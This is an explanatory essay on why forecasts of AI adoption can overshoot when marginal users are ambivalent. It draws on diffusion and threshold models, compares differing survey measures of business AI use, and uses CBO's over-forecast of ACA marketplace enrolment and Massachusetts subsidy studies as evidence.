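# Why forecasts of AI adoption may overshoot when marginal users are ambivalent

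## What an adoption forecast assumes about the marginal user

An adoption forecast estimates how many people or firms will take up a new product, technology or public programme, and by when. Manufacturers use such forecasts to size factories, governments use them to write budgets, and economists use them to estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) may add to national output. Some forecasts turn out far too high. In January 2015 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of laws for the US Congress, projected in *Insurance Coverage Provisions of the Affordable Care Act* (2015) that an average of 21 million people would have health insurance through the Act's marketplaces in 2016. CMS (2016), the federal agency in charge of the marketplaces, counted an average of 10.4 million paid-up enrollees over the first half of that year.

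A careful forecast of AI adoption can come out at double the true figure, and marginal users may be part of the reason. A marginal user is a person or firm whose decision would flip with a small change in price, effort or quality. An ambivalent user is one whose expected net benefit from adopting is close to zero, whether positive or negative. Net benefit is what adopting is worth to the user, minus the price and the hassle cost (the time, effort and disruption of adopting). If a forecaster counts a large group of ambivalent users as adopters and slightly underestimates the hassle cost, most of that group can turn out not to adopt.

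Ambivalent users and marginal users overlap but are not the same. An office worker may be ambivalent about a writing assistant that her employer has told everyone to use, but she is not a marginal user, because the decision isn't hers. Ambivalent people can also care a lot about the choice. Someone who expects $1,000 of benefit from a tool and $990 of cost has a lot at stake, and a 2% error in either estimate could change the decision.

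### Four numbers multiplied together

Most forecasts of what a technology will do, however elaborate, come down to a product:

eligible population × share adopting × intensity of use × gain per unit of use

A forecast of the value of adoption multiplies four factors: the eligible population (everyone who could adopt), take-up (the share who do), intensity (how much each adopter uses the product), and the value of each unit of use. For example, if 30% of 1 million eligible firms adopt a hypothetical software tool, each uses it for 200 hours a year, and each hour saves $10, the forecast is $600 million a year. A forecast of adopters alone uses only the first two factors and gives 300,000 firms.

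Each factor can be wrong separately, and the total may hide the error. If only 150,000 firms adopt, half the number forecast, but each uses the tool for 400 hours, the total is still $600 million and the forecast looks accurate. Errors in the same direction compound, so four factors that are each 20% too high give a total slightly more than twice the true one. Some of the overestimate of marketplace enrollment came from an error in the eligible population, not from ambivalence. *Assessing ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (Levitt, Claxton and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that employers were not dropping health coverage as CBO had expected, and workers with affordable coverage at work do not qualify for marketplace subsidies.

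The factors are also correlated, which can be easy to miss when they are multiplied together. Keen users adopt first, and the last user to adopt is, more or less by definition, the one with the least to gain, and probably uses the tool less as well. A forecaster who measures hours and savings among early adopters, then applies those averages to everyone who will ever adopt, overstates the total even if the number of adopters is right.

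Forecasts of AI's economic effect are built the same way. The OECD's 2025 paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* combines estimates of the gains in particular kinds of work, evidence on how much activity is exposed to AI, and likely future adoption rates. Exposure serves as the eligible population. Across three scenarios, the estimates for the more exposed countries range from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth.

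### Four ways to estimate the share who adopt

Forecasters can't observe what share of people or firms will adopt a product before it has spread, so they estimate it indirectly. The most obvious way is to survey people or firms about what they will do and convert these stated intentions into expected purchases. But saying yes takes little effort, and the hassle of adopting comes later, so an ambivalent person can sincerely say yes and then never get round to it.

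Forecasters with some sales data can fit a diffusion curve, the S-shaped path that cumulative adoption tends to follow. The curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens as it nears a ceiling, the share of the population that will ever adopt under given conditions.

Simulation models start from individuals. CBO used one for its insurance marketplace forecast. Its analysts took a representative sample of individuals and families, with their incomes, jobs, health and existing insurance, and changed the net cost of each insurance option as the law would change it. They then estimated who would switch, using published research on how strongly people and employers respond to price. The model represents marginal users explicitly, but the assumed response to price determines their number, so an error in that assumption makes the number wrong.

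Analogy is the oldest and loosest forecasting method. The forecaster assumes that a new technology will spread, or pay off, much as an earlier one did. In *Miracle or Myth*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, the kind that can raise productivity across a whole economy. The weakness of the method is the choice of earlier technology. In *The Bass Model*, a teaching note on forecasting, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn warn of a "success bias". Most past data describe innovations that succeeded, so almost any new product looks promising by comparison. Little is known about how sales of the failures went, so forecasters have no adoption curves that reflect people's indifference to those products.

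In practice, forecasters mix these methods. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) projects the spread of self-driving cars with a diffusion curve, and explains that it does so because there was too little adoption history to estimate from. Such a curve may look like a summary of data when it is mostly judgement.

### The Bass curve

The standard diffusion curve comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who set it out in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). His basic assumption was that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. He tested the idea on eleven consumer durables, found that it gave good predictions of when sales had peaked and how high, and went on to forecast sales of colour television sets. In the form that forecasters fit to data, the equation is

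$$n(t) = \left[\,p + \frac{q}{m}\,N(t-1)\right]\left[\,m - N(t-1)\right]$$

where n(t) is the number of new adopters in period t and N(t−1) is the number who had already adopted by the end of the period before. The second bracket is simply the people left to adopt. The first is the chance that each of them does so now.

Three parameters do the work:

- p, the coefficient of innovation, is the part of that chance which does not depend on what anyone else has done.
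- q, the coefficient of imitation, measures how much the chance rises as the product spreads. When half of the eventual adopters have it, imitation adds half of q.
- m is the ceiling, here a number of people: everyone who will ever adopt.

Lilien and colleagues give the example of a room temperature control unit, with p at 0.1, q at 0.41 and m at 16 million. In the first period nobody has one, so 10% of the 16 million people buy, or 1.6 million. In the second period a tenth of the market has one, so everyone else's chance of buying rises to 0.1 plus a tenth of 0.41, or 14.1%. About 2 million of the remaining 14.4 million people then buy. Sales peak at roughly 2.5 million in the fourth period, then decline because fewer people are left to buy. If q is smaller than p, sales are highest at launch and fall from there, as with a blockbuster film.

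This equation has no terms for price, hassle or benefit. Any belief the forecaster has about ambivalent people is already built into m, the ceiling on adoption, and the model assumes that everyone counted in m eventually adopts. Bass and two colleagues later added price and advertising, but in their version a price cut only speeds up adoption and leaves m unchanged. Other extensions let m vary with price. A Bass forecast therefore depends heavily on how m was set. Lilien and colleagues recommend setting it separately, for example from a survey of long-term purchase intentions. A curve that appears to be based on sales may then depend on what people said they would do, and m will be too high if they overstated their intentions. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* shows the opposite risk in simulations, where estimating m from early sales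 can make it 20% too low.

### The threshold model

Heiman et al. (2022) treat imitation models, of which Bass's is the best known, as one of two leading frameworks for studying how innovations spread. The other is the threshold model, and there the individual's decision comes first. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe diffusion as the result of many separate decisions, each often a comparison of uncertain benefits with uncertain costs. Written as a rule, user i adopts if

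$$b_i = v_i - \text{price} - h_i > 0$$

where v is what adopting is worth to that user, h is the user's hassle cost and b is the net benefit. The share adopting is then the share of the population whose net benefit is above zero.

The threshold model also produces an S-curve, without any imitation. Suppose users' net benefits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100, and the average user would initially lose $250 by adopting. At first, 0.6% adopt. If the product then gets better or cheaper by $100 a year, adoption rises to 6.7%, 30.9%, 69.1%, 93.3% and 99.4%. A forecaster who fitted Bass's equation to these figures would find what looked like strong word of mouth. If the product stopped getting better or cheaper partway through, the forecast would be too high, because adoption would stop growing while the fitted curve kept rising towards m.

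Which approach forecasts better depends on the case. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) tests several models on predicting adoption in quarters that were not used to fit them. The Bass curve missed by 47% on average, which the paper attributes to the data coming from an early stage, before adoption had taken on the S-shape that the equation fits. The best model of individual choices, a dynamic one in which households can compare buying now with buying later, missed by 16%. A simpler choice model, which looked only at the financial value of installing panels today, missed by 43%, hardly better than Bass. This is a single product, and solar panels are an unusually long-lived purchase, but the result suggests that the cost side of the threshold rule should include the value of waiting, and waiting is especially attractive to someone whose net benefit today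 is about zero.

### Two populations with the same forecast

The threshold model also defines ambivalence for a whole population, as a high density of users with near-zero net benefit. A hypothetical example shows why that density matters more than the headline adoption rate.

Population A is the one above in its fourth year, when net benefits have a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $100. Population B has a mean of $500 and a standard deviation of $1,000. In both, the mean is half a standard deviation above zero, so 69.1% of people adopt. Then a change the forecaster did not foresee lowers or raises everyone's net benefit by $100. It may be a hassle, such as a tedious security review, or an improvement.

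| | Forecast | After an unforeseen $100 hassle cost | After an unforeseen $100 improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A (mean $50, s.d. $100) | 69.1% | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| Population B (mean $500, s.d. $1,000) | 69.1% | 65.5% | 72.6% |

The same $100 surprise that causes a large error in the forecast for A causes only a small one in the forecast for B. In A, 34% of people have a net benefit within $50 of zero, compared with 3.5% in B. Most people in B would either gain or lose a lot by adopting, so $100 would not change their decision.

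The two populations have the same adoption rate but respond differently to price. If the product costs $100, a 1% price rise, or one dollar, drives off about 0.5% of the adopters in A but only 0.05% in B. Economists call the percentage change in quantity demanded for a 1% change in price the price elasticity of demand. It is, among other things, a rough measure of how many people are close to switching between adopting and not adopting.

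When many potential users are ambivalent about adopting AI, a small error in estimating the costs or benefits can make a forecast far too high or far too low. The forecast overshoots only if the forecaster has underestimated the costs of adopting or overestimated the benefits. If the error runs the other way, many of the same undecided people adopt and the forecast is too low.

The two misses are not equally large. In population A, the extra cost lowers adoption by 38 points while the improvement raises it by only 24, because more than two-thirds of people are already adopters, leaving fewer to gain than to lose. A forecaster who was equally likely to be $100 too optimistic or $100 too pessimistic would see average adoption of 62%, seven points below the forecast, even though the errors were unbiased. The asymmetry reverses for a forecast that starts below half. In population A a year earlier,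 at 30.9%, the same two errors give 6.7% or 69.1%, an average of about 38%, seven points above the forecast. So for a technology that most people have not yet adopted, unbiased errors about costs and benefits would push forecasts towards being too low. An overshoot at that stage is better evidence that the forecaster missed some costs or treated the benefits enthusiasts report as typical of everyone else.

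## Deciding what counts as adoption

Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2023 that half of all businesses would be using AI by the autumn of 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates a Census Bureau survey, puts the share at 25.0% of US businesses in the two weeks to 1 November. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that 56.8% of businesses using the payments platform Ramp paid for AI in October. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, report that 89% of respondents work for organizations that regularly use AI. Measured against these three figures, the forecast was twice as high as it should have been, slightly too low and far too low, respectively.

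Nobody can score a forecast of AI adoption until it has a fixed unit to count (such as firms or workers), a fixed time window in which use has to happen, and a fixed threshold for how much use qualifies.

The Bass curve counts everyone who has ever adopted, so a firm that tried a chatbot in 2024 and gave it up stays in the total. The Census survey covers only the last two weeks, so it would leave that firm out. It would also miss some occasional users. A builder who uses AI on one random day a month has roughly an even chance of using it in any two-week window. Many occasional users are probably ambivalent, so the definition can determine whether marginal users count as adopters.

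### Five measures of current use

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of the main US measures, all of them surveys. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) to firms every two weeks. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) is a quarterly survey of individuals about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU). The other two measures in the table are Ramp's index of payments and McKinsey's survey.

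| Measure | Population | What counts as adoption | Figure and date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | US businesses with employees, excluding farms | Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% of firms, two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| RPS | US workers | Uses generative AI for work | 41% of workers, November 2025 | Allen |
| SBU | US firms, through their senior executives | Firm uses AI | 78%, weighted by employment, November 2025 (54% for large language models, the technology behind chatbots) | Allen |
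| Ramp AI Index | More than 85,000 US businesses that pay bills through Ramp | Paid for an AI product or service during the month | 56.8% of those businesses, October 2026 | Kharazian |
| McKinsey survey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Organization regularly uses AI in at least one business function | 89% of respondents, May–June 2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |

The dates differ, but they explain little of the spread. In November 2025, the figures for the same country were 41% in the RPS, 78% in the SBU and about 17% in BTOS.

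### Why the figures run from a quarter to nearly nine-tenths

The same AI use can produce several correct adoption rates, depending on what is counted. Suppose there are ten firms, nine with 10 employees and one with 110, and only the largest uses AI. If each firm counts equally, adoption is 10%. If firms are weighted by number of employees, adoption is 55%, because 110 of the 200 workers are at the firm that uses AI. If only 30 people at that firm use it themselves, 15% of workers use AI.

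BTOS counts each firm once, and most American firms are tiny. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of the total, by Allen's figures, but employ only about 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of the total and employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six BTOS surveys up to 4 October 2026 for each size of firm:

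| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The average for all firms over the same six surveys was 23.3%, the same as for firms with one to four employees, which make up more than half of all firms. Weighting Willison's rates by Allen's employment shares gives a rate of about 34%. That is probably too low, because adoption tends to keep rising with size within the largest size group.

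The Census Bureau has done this calculation properly, though for an earlier period. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, covers November 2025 to January 2026 and uses extra questions that the Bureau attached to BTOS. It gives four adoption rates from one survey of one population:

| | Each firm counts once | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses AI in a business function | 18% | 32% |
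| Workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | 41% |

Weighting raises the headline rate by 14 points, from 18% to 32%, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap of about 60 points between BTOS and the SBU. Allen, who wrote before the Census paper came out, thought the biggest cause was probably the difference in samples and units of analysis, but the Census figures suggest that something else matters more.

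Adoption estimates may also depend on who answers the survey. The SBU goes to senior executives, and for *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) also surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, finding that 69% of firms actively use AI. Allen notes the paper's argument that executives are in the best position to know, but also worries that they may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

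The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* explains that the Bureau selects businesses by tax number, that one address can receive several invitations, and that answering is voluntary. A large company with several tax numbers may therefore count as several businesses. The survey goes to whoever opens the email or letter, and the person answering for one of these businesses may know nothing about AI use in the others. In late 2025, about 20,000 of the roughly 200,000 invited businesses responded to each survey.

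Some respondents answer "do not know". Allen puts their share at 10–11% in late 2025, and BTOS seems to keep them in the denominator. In health care and social assistance, Kent Applied reports 27.6% yes and 63.0% no for the two weeks to 4 October. If the remaining 9.4% answered "do not know", the rate among firms that gave a definite answer is 30.5%. That is about 3 points higher, far too little to close a gap of 60 points.

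Workers' answers are a rough check on both firm surveys. If 41% of workers use generative AI, the firms with at least one such worker must employ more than 41% of the workforce, unless everyone at those firms uses it. The Census paper's weighted figure for worker use is only 41%. The worker survey and BTOS don't cover exactly the same people (BTOS leaves out government, for example), but the comparison suggests that BTOS misses a good deal of use at work. The SBU's 54% for large language models fits the worker survey better.

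That doesn't make BTOS wrong, because its designers wanted to capture significant use. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the original question asked about using AI in production, "rather than to carry out simple tasks like drafting emails". Allen suspects respondents may still read the question as being about production.

Adoption figures depend on how much use counts as adoption. In the RPS, 41% of workers used generative AI for work at all, 35% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day of that week. McKinsey's figure is 89% if it includes every organization that uses AI, but 44% of those organizations, or 39% of all respondents, say they are scaling it across the enterprise. A forecaster who counts everyone above the lowest threshold and assumes they all use AI as much as daily users do makes the mistake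 about intensity described in the previous section.

Ramp's index counts a business as an adopter when transaction data show a payment for AI. Ramp argues that surveys can underreport use when questions are unclear or adoption is changing quickly. Payments are also harder to exaggerate than survey answers, but the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). It also misses purchases outside Ramp, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*, and a payment doesn't prove that anyone used the product.

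These omissions would all make Ramp's figure too low, yet it is more than twice the BTOS figure. The most likely explanation is the sample. Ramp's customers chose a fairly new platform for cards and invoices, and may well be quicker than the average business to buy other new software. Their AI spending is also very uneven. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive through Ramp, while the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month. Counting paying firms gives a firm with a few subscriptions the same weight as one with thousands of agents.

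McKinsey's sample resembles the average business less than Ramp's does. Benaich notes that 36% of the respondents work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and that McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output. At least 1,490 of the 1,719 respondents (87%) use AI in their own jobs, more than twice the rate the RPS found among American workers. Nearly three-quarters of those users are senior managers or executives. McKinsey's 89% figure describes organizations that employ people like this, so it would be much too high as an estimate for all firms.

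### When the question changes

A single survey can produce different adoption rates if its wording changes. In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the first result as 3.7%. The rate rose to just under 10% by September 2025.

Data collection then stopped for the federal government shutdown, from 1 October to 13 November 2025. When it resumed on 17 November, the question covered AI use "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%.

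The Bureau never ran the two questions side by side, so nobody can measure exactly how much of that jump came from the wording. But the old series had risen by 3.9 points in its last year, or about a third of a point a month, and at that pace two months of growth would have added less than one point. So about seven of the nearly eight extra points came from the new wording, and measured use almost doubled with little change in what firms were doing.

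The effect varied a lot by industry, so no single factor converts old BTOS figures into new ones. Allen found that measured use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A consultancy that uses AI to analyse a client's data uses it to produce its service, so it could say yes under either wording, while a factory that uses AI only to write advertisements could say yes only under the second. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that sales and marketing was the most common use among adopting firms, at 52%, which fits this explanation.

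A change in a survey question's wording can even make a forecast that was too high look too low. Someone who predicted in early 2025 that BTOS would show 12% of firms using AI by the end of the year would seem to have guessed much too low, because the published figure for December was just under 18%. Under the question BTOS used at the time of the prediction, the December figure would have been somewhere near 10.5%, making the forecast slightly too high.

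Short-term movements in the series can also mislead forecasters. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo that appeared to show large firms' use of AI falling from about 14% to 12%. A forecaster fitting a diffusion curve then might have concluded that large firms were near their ceiling. Under the broader question, their rate later rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. No one can tell whether the narrower kind of use also recovered, because the Bureau had stopped asking about it.

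The question changed again on 19 October 2026 and now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison quotes the new text and the Census Bureau's explanation, from the survey's page, that it updated the wording because of Executive Order 14434, a September 2026 order on super intelligence. The examples also changed, from techniques such as machine learning and voice recognition in the 2025 question to business uses such as SI-powered forecasting or virtual SI agents for customer service. The unfamiliar name might lead some firms to say no, while the practical examples might prompt others to say yes.

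The first results give no sign of a break. Kent Applied's table shows 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October, the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two with the new. A better test compares the same businesses with themselves, since each one gets the survey every twelve weeks:

- The group that reported 24.2% in October had reported 21.8% in late July.
- The group that reported 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November had reported 22.4% in early August.

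These are rises of 2.4 and 2.6 points. In the six surveys before the change, the national rate had risen by between 1.8 and 3.2 points over the previous twelve weeks, so the new results look normal. There could still be an effect of less than a point that is too small to distinguish from noise.

### Five things to write down

Before comparing any forecast with any outcome, write down the following for both of them.

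1. **The population.** State which firms or people could have been counted, including the country. This is easy to lose in retelling. The St. Louis Fed's post begins by reporting that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but the Ramp figure behind it covers only Ramp's customers.
2. **The unit and its weight.** Say whether the percentage is of firms, of workers, or of firms weighted by employment. It has to match whatever it will be multiplied by. A share of firms multiplied by the number of workers is a meaningless number, and usually too small a one, because large firms adopt more.
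3. **The threshold.** Say what the user has to do: any use, regular use, use in a business function, or payment. If the forecast goes on to estimate savings or revenue, the threshold should be close to the kind of use that produces them.
4. **The window and the date.** "Used in the last two weeks", "paid this month" and "ever tried" give different answers for the same firm, most of all for a firm that uses AI now and then.
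5. **The instrument.** Name the survey or dataset, copy out the exact question, note who answers it, and decide in advance what happens if the wording changes. The simplest rule is to score the forecast on the last result before the change.

With those five things filled in, the forecast from the start of this section is that at least 50% of US employer businesses, each counted once, will report in BTOS that they used AI in any business function during the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The actual figure was 24.6%, about half the forecast.

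Many published forecasts leave out most of this information, and the forecasters may not be available to ask. The table of five measures can still help in judging some of these forecasts. A forecast that 95% of businesses would be using AI by late 2026 was too high on every measure, and a forecast of 15% was too low on every measure. For a forecast between 25% and 89%, the answer depends on a definition that the forecaster never gave.

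## Checking cost sensitivity: forecasts of health insurance enrolment

Once a forecast has a clear definition, the next step is to check how strongly it assumes people respond to cost. The insurance marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act (ACA) created in the United States are an unusually good case for this because a formula in the law set what most customers paid, CBO projected enrolment years ahead, and the government counted the people who paid their premiums. Congress has since both lowered and raised the price, so several forecasts of how people would respond can be compared with what happened.

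### What customers paid

The marketplaces are websites, run by the federal government or by a state, where people buy private health insurance for themselves. Coverage began in 2014. Insurers must accept people who are already ill. They can also sell much the same plans directly to customers.

Most marketplace customers receive a tax credit that lowers their premium. According to CBO's *The Effects of Not Extending the Expanded Premium Tax Credits* (2024), the credit equals the benchmark premium (the price of the second-cheapest "silver," or mid-range, plan in the area) minus a maximum contribution that depends on household income. If the benchmark plan costs $450 a month and a household's maximum contribution is $150, the credit is $300. The household can spend it on any plan, so a $380 plan costs it $80. If the benchmark premium rises to $500, the credit rises to $350 and the household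 still pays $150 for the benchmark plan. A household without a credit pays the whole increase.

Until 2021, the credit went only to people with incomes between 100% and 400% of the federal poverty level. People in this range did not qualify if an employer offered them affordable insurance or if they were eligible for public coverage such as Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes.

The ACA also had a mandate that required most legal residents to have insurance or pay a penalty. In a 2014 estimate on its *Affordable Care Act* page, CBO expected 30 million people to be uninsured in 2016, but only 4 million of them to pay the penalty, at about $1,000 each. Most of the rest would be exempt.

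The CBO simulation described in the first section needed estimates of how both individuals and employers respond to price. More than half of Americans under 65 have insurance through work, according to CBO's review of these forecasts, and an employer's offer affects whether its workers can get subsidies. A company deciding whether to keep its health plan was therefore a marginal user in the forecast, and its decision could change the coverage of thousands of people at once.

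### Three projections and the outcome

The table gives average monthly enrolment in millions. The projections come from CBO (2010), CBO's March 2015 baseline and CBO's *Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance Coverage for People Under Age 65* (2016).

| Year | Projected in August 2010 | Projected in March 2015 | Projected in March 2016 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8.6 | | | 5.5 |
| 2015 | 13.6 | 11 | | 9.5 |
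| 2016 | 21.6 | 21 | 12 | 10.0 |
| 2017 | 22.9 | 24 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 2018 | 24.7 | 24 | 18 | 9.9 |
| 2019 | 24.7 | 23 | 19 | 9.8 |
| 2020 | 24.6 | 23 | 19 | 10.4 |

The actual figures from 2016 onwards are CMS data that the health policy blog xpostfactoid compiled. They are full-year averages, so the 2016 figure is a little lower than the first-half average of 10.4 million in the first section. The 2014 figure is from ACA Signups' *Six Years of ACA Exchange Effectuations in One Graph*, and CBO's own count for 2015 is from the same site's *NOT Breaking*.

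The first two years looked like a slow start. The websites had serious technical problems at launch, and the first sign-up period ran into April 2014, which left many customers with coverage for only part of that year. A forecaster could reasonably have expected enrolment to catch up.

Enrolment stayed close to 10 million for five years, although every projection showed it rising. The March 2016 projection is the most instructive because CBO already knew that sign-ups had been lower than expected. It cut its 2016 figure from 21 million to 12 million but kept most of the steep growth it had projected earlier, and its projection for 2019 was 94% too high.

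### Where the missing customers were

CBO's March 2015 and March 2016 reports both estimate how the ACA would change coverage in 2016. The differences between them show where CBO thought the roughly 10 million missing marketplace customers had gone. They suggest an explanation other than 10 million people looking at marketplace insurance and deciding it wasn't worth the money. The figures are in millions of people under 65. The first row includes the Basic Health Program, which lets states offer some low-income people coverage in place of subsidised marketplace plans.

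| Effect of the ACA on coverage in 2016 | March 2015 estimate | March 2016 estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplaces and Basic Health Program | +21 | +13 | −8 |
| Employer coverage | −6 | −2 | +4 |
| Bought outside the marketplaces, and other | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| Medicaid and children's programme | +12 | +13 | +1 |
| Uninsured | −23 | −22 | +1 |

Of the 8 million people dropped from the marketplace projection, 4 million had kept insurance through work, 2 million were buying it elsewhere and 1 million were on Medicaid or the related programme for children. Only the remaining 1 million added to the number of people without insurance.

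These estimates are rounded, and average marketplace enrolment in 2016 was about 2 million below the revised figure. But even if all 2 million went uninsured, people going without insurance would explain only about 3 million of the roughly 10 million shortfall.

Employers made the biggest difference, because they kept health plans that CBO had expected some of them to drop. Levitt and colleagues suggested that the incentives to keep a plan were stronger than expected. Firms with 50 or more full-time workers faced penalties for not offering affordable coverage, and workers pay no tax on health benefits. In the threshold model's terms, CBO had counted firms as close to switching when they were not.

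Whether people who buy insurance outside the marketplaces count as adopters depends on the definition of adoption. People who don't qualify for a credit have little reason to use a marketplace, since they can buy the same kind of plan directly from an insurer or broker. CBO first forecast 6 million unsubsidised marketplace customers for 2016, later cut that to 2 million, and estimated that 9 million people were buying individual insurance elsewhere. A forecast of people with ACA-compliant insurance would have counted many of those 9 million as adopters.

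Levitt and colleagues found that, among uninsured people who could have used the marketplaces, gains in coverage between 2013 and 2014 were smallest at two income levels. One was below 150% of the poverty level, where credits are largest but people have the least money and are hard to reach. The other was between 300% and 400%, where the credits shrink quickly. In a poll they cite, 46% of uninsured adults said they had tried to get coverage and found it too expensive. In another, 82% said nobody had contacted them about the law in the previous six months, so some of them may not have known what help was available.

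Healthy people have less to gain from insurance, and their reluctance to buy it shows in the age of enrollees. According to *Declining Obamacare Participation*, by Republican staff of the Joint Economic Committee, people aged 18 to 34 made up 27% of enrollees in 2017, compared with the 40% that economists had thought necessary to keep premiums stable. The penalty for going uninsured was supposed to bring in young, healthy people, but it seems to have been too weak.

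### Two reviews of the same forecaster

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Did the CBO Do in Forecasting the ACA's Impact?* (2015) describes a review by Sherry Glied of New York University and colleagues, who compared CBO's cost and enrolment projections with those of four other forecasters and judged CBO's projections "reasonably accurate". The review came out in December 2015, just before the year when CBO had expected enrolment to nearly double.

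CBO's own 2017 review also covered that year, for federal spending on marketplace subsidies and on people newly eligible for Medicaid. For 2014 and 2015 combined, the March 2010 estimate was 14% too high and a May 2013 estimate was 14% too low. For 2016, the same two estimates were 43% and 29% too high. CMS's actuaries, the RAND Corporation and the Lewin Group also made forecasts in 2010, and their average for 2016 was about the same as CBO's, so the mistake was a common one.

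The spending forecast for the first two years looks much better than the enrolment forecast, which was 56% too high in 2014 and 43% too high in 2015. One reason is that higher spending per enrollee offset some of the shortfall in enrolment. American Action Forum's *Comparing ACA Projections to Actual Performance* calculates that each marketplace enrollee cost about $830 a year more than CBO had projected, partly because a larger share of enrollees received credits.

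In March 2015 CBO projected that the ACA would add 14 million people to Medicaid and the children's programme in 2025. A year later it raised that to 18 million, and added $146 billion to projected spending over ten years. In a later presentation, CBO raised its projection for people newly eligible by another 1 to 2 million in most years, mainly because it expected a larger share of them to enrol. Forecasts for the same law were therefore too low for Medicaid, where most people pay no premium, and too high for the insurance that people had to pay for.

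### What a $40 premium does to take-up

The best evidence on marginal users comes from Commonwealth Care, a subsidised insurance programme that Massachusetts set up a few years before the ACA. *Subsidizing Health Insurance for Low-Income Adults* (Finkelstein, Hendren and Shepard, 2019) covers adults in the programme who had incomes up to 300% of the poverty level and no other source of coverage.

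The state's premiums rose in steps with income. The cheapest plan was free just below 150% of the poverty level and cost $39 a month just above it, and the price jumped again at 200% and 250%. People just below and just above a threshold should be nearly identical except for the price they faced, so any sudden fall in enrolment there is probably due to the premium. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It would fail if people had understated their incomes to get under a threshold, but applicants couldn't easily see how the state converted their income into a percentage, and the study found little sign of manipulation.

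| Income threshold | Monthly premium, cheapest plan | Take-up in 2011 | Fall in take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% of poverty level | $0 to $39 | 94% to 70% | 26% |
| 200% | $39 to $77 | 76% to 56% | 27% |
| 250% | $77 to $116 | 58% to 44% | 24% |

Each rise of about $40 in the monthly premium cut take-up by about a quarter. Pooling the data from 2009 to 2013 gives larger falls in enrolment, between 31% and 37%.

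The percentage falls in take-up are more reliable than the levels because they come almost directly from enrolment records. To estimate the levels, Finkelstein and colleagues also needed to know how many people were eligible, and their data conflicted. Dividing actual enrollees by a survey estimate of the eligible population gave average take-up of 37%, but 63% of eligible people in the same survey said they had insurance. They thought 63% was closer to the truth and scaled the eligible population down to match it. If they were wrong, take-up at every price was lower than in the table.

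Take-up fell by 24, 20 and 14 percentage points at the three steps. In population A, the more ambivalent of the two hypothetical populations in the first section, about 13% of people have net benefits in a $39 band around zero. A real population can have an even larger share of people near the threshold. A forecast of Commonwealth Care enrolment that left out a cost equivalent to $40 a month would have been off by 14 to 24 points.

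The median person was willing to pay only about $100 a month for a health insurance plan that cost the insurer about $420. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that at most half of eligible people would buy insurance if premiums were 25% of cost, and that at least a fifth would still go uninsured if premiums were 10% of cost.

One likely reason is that people without insurance still get some medical care and don't pay all of the bill. A product's value to a buyer depends on how much better it is than the alternative, so the value of a paid AI tool depends on what the free ones can do. A forecaster who estimates that value from what the product costs to supply, or from everything it can do, can put it far too high.

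The people who left when the premium rose were also healthier than those who stayed. At the first threshold, average monthly claims per remaining enrollee went up by $47. Massachusetts had its own mandate at the time, with a penalty set at half the cheapest premium, but they left anyway.

### Hassle costs when the price is zero

The Massachusetts figures for what people would pay for insurance already reflect the trouble of getting it. Applicants had to fill in one form to show that they were eligible and another to choose a plan. Separating the effect of this hassle from the effect of price requires a case in which the number of steps changes but the price stays the same.

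For some years Massachusetts automatically enrolled people who qualified for a free health insurance plan but had not chosen one. Then it stopped, and they had to choose a plan themselves. Shepard and Wagner, in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (2022), found that this one extra step reduced enrolment by 33% and disproportionately kept out people who were young, healthy or poor.

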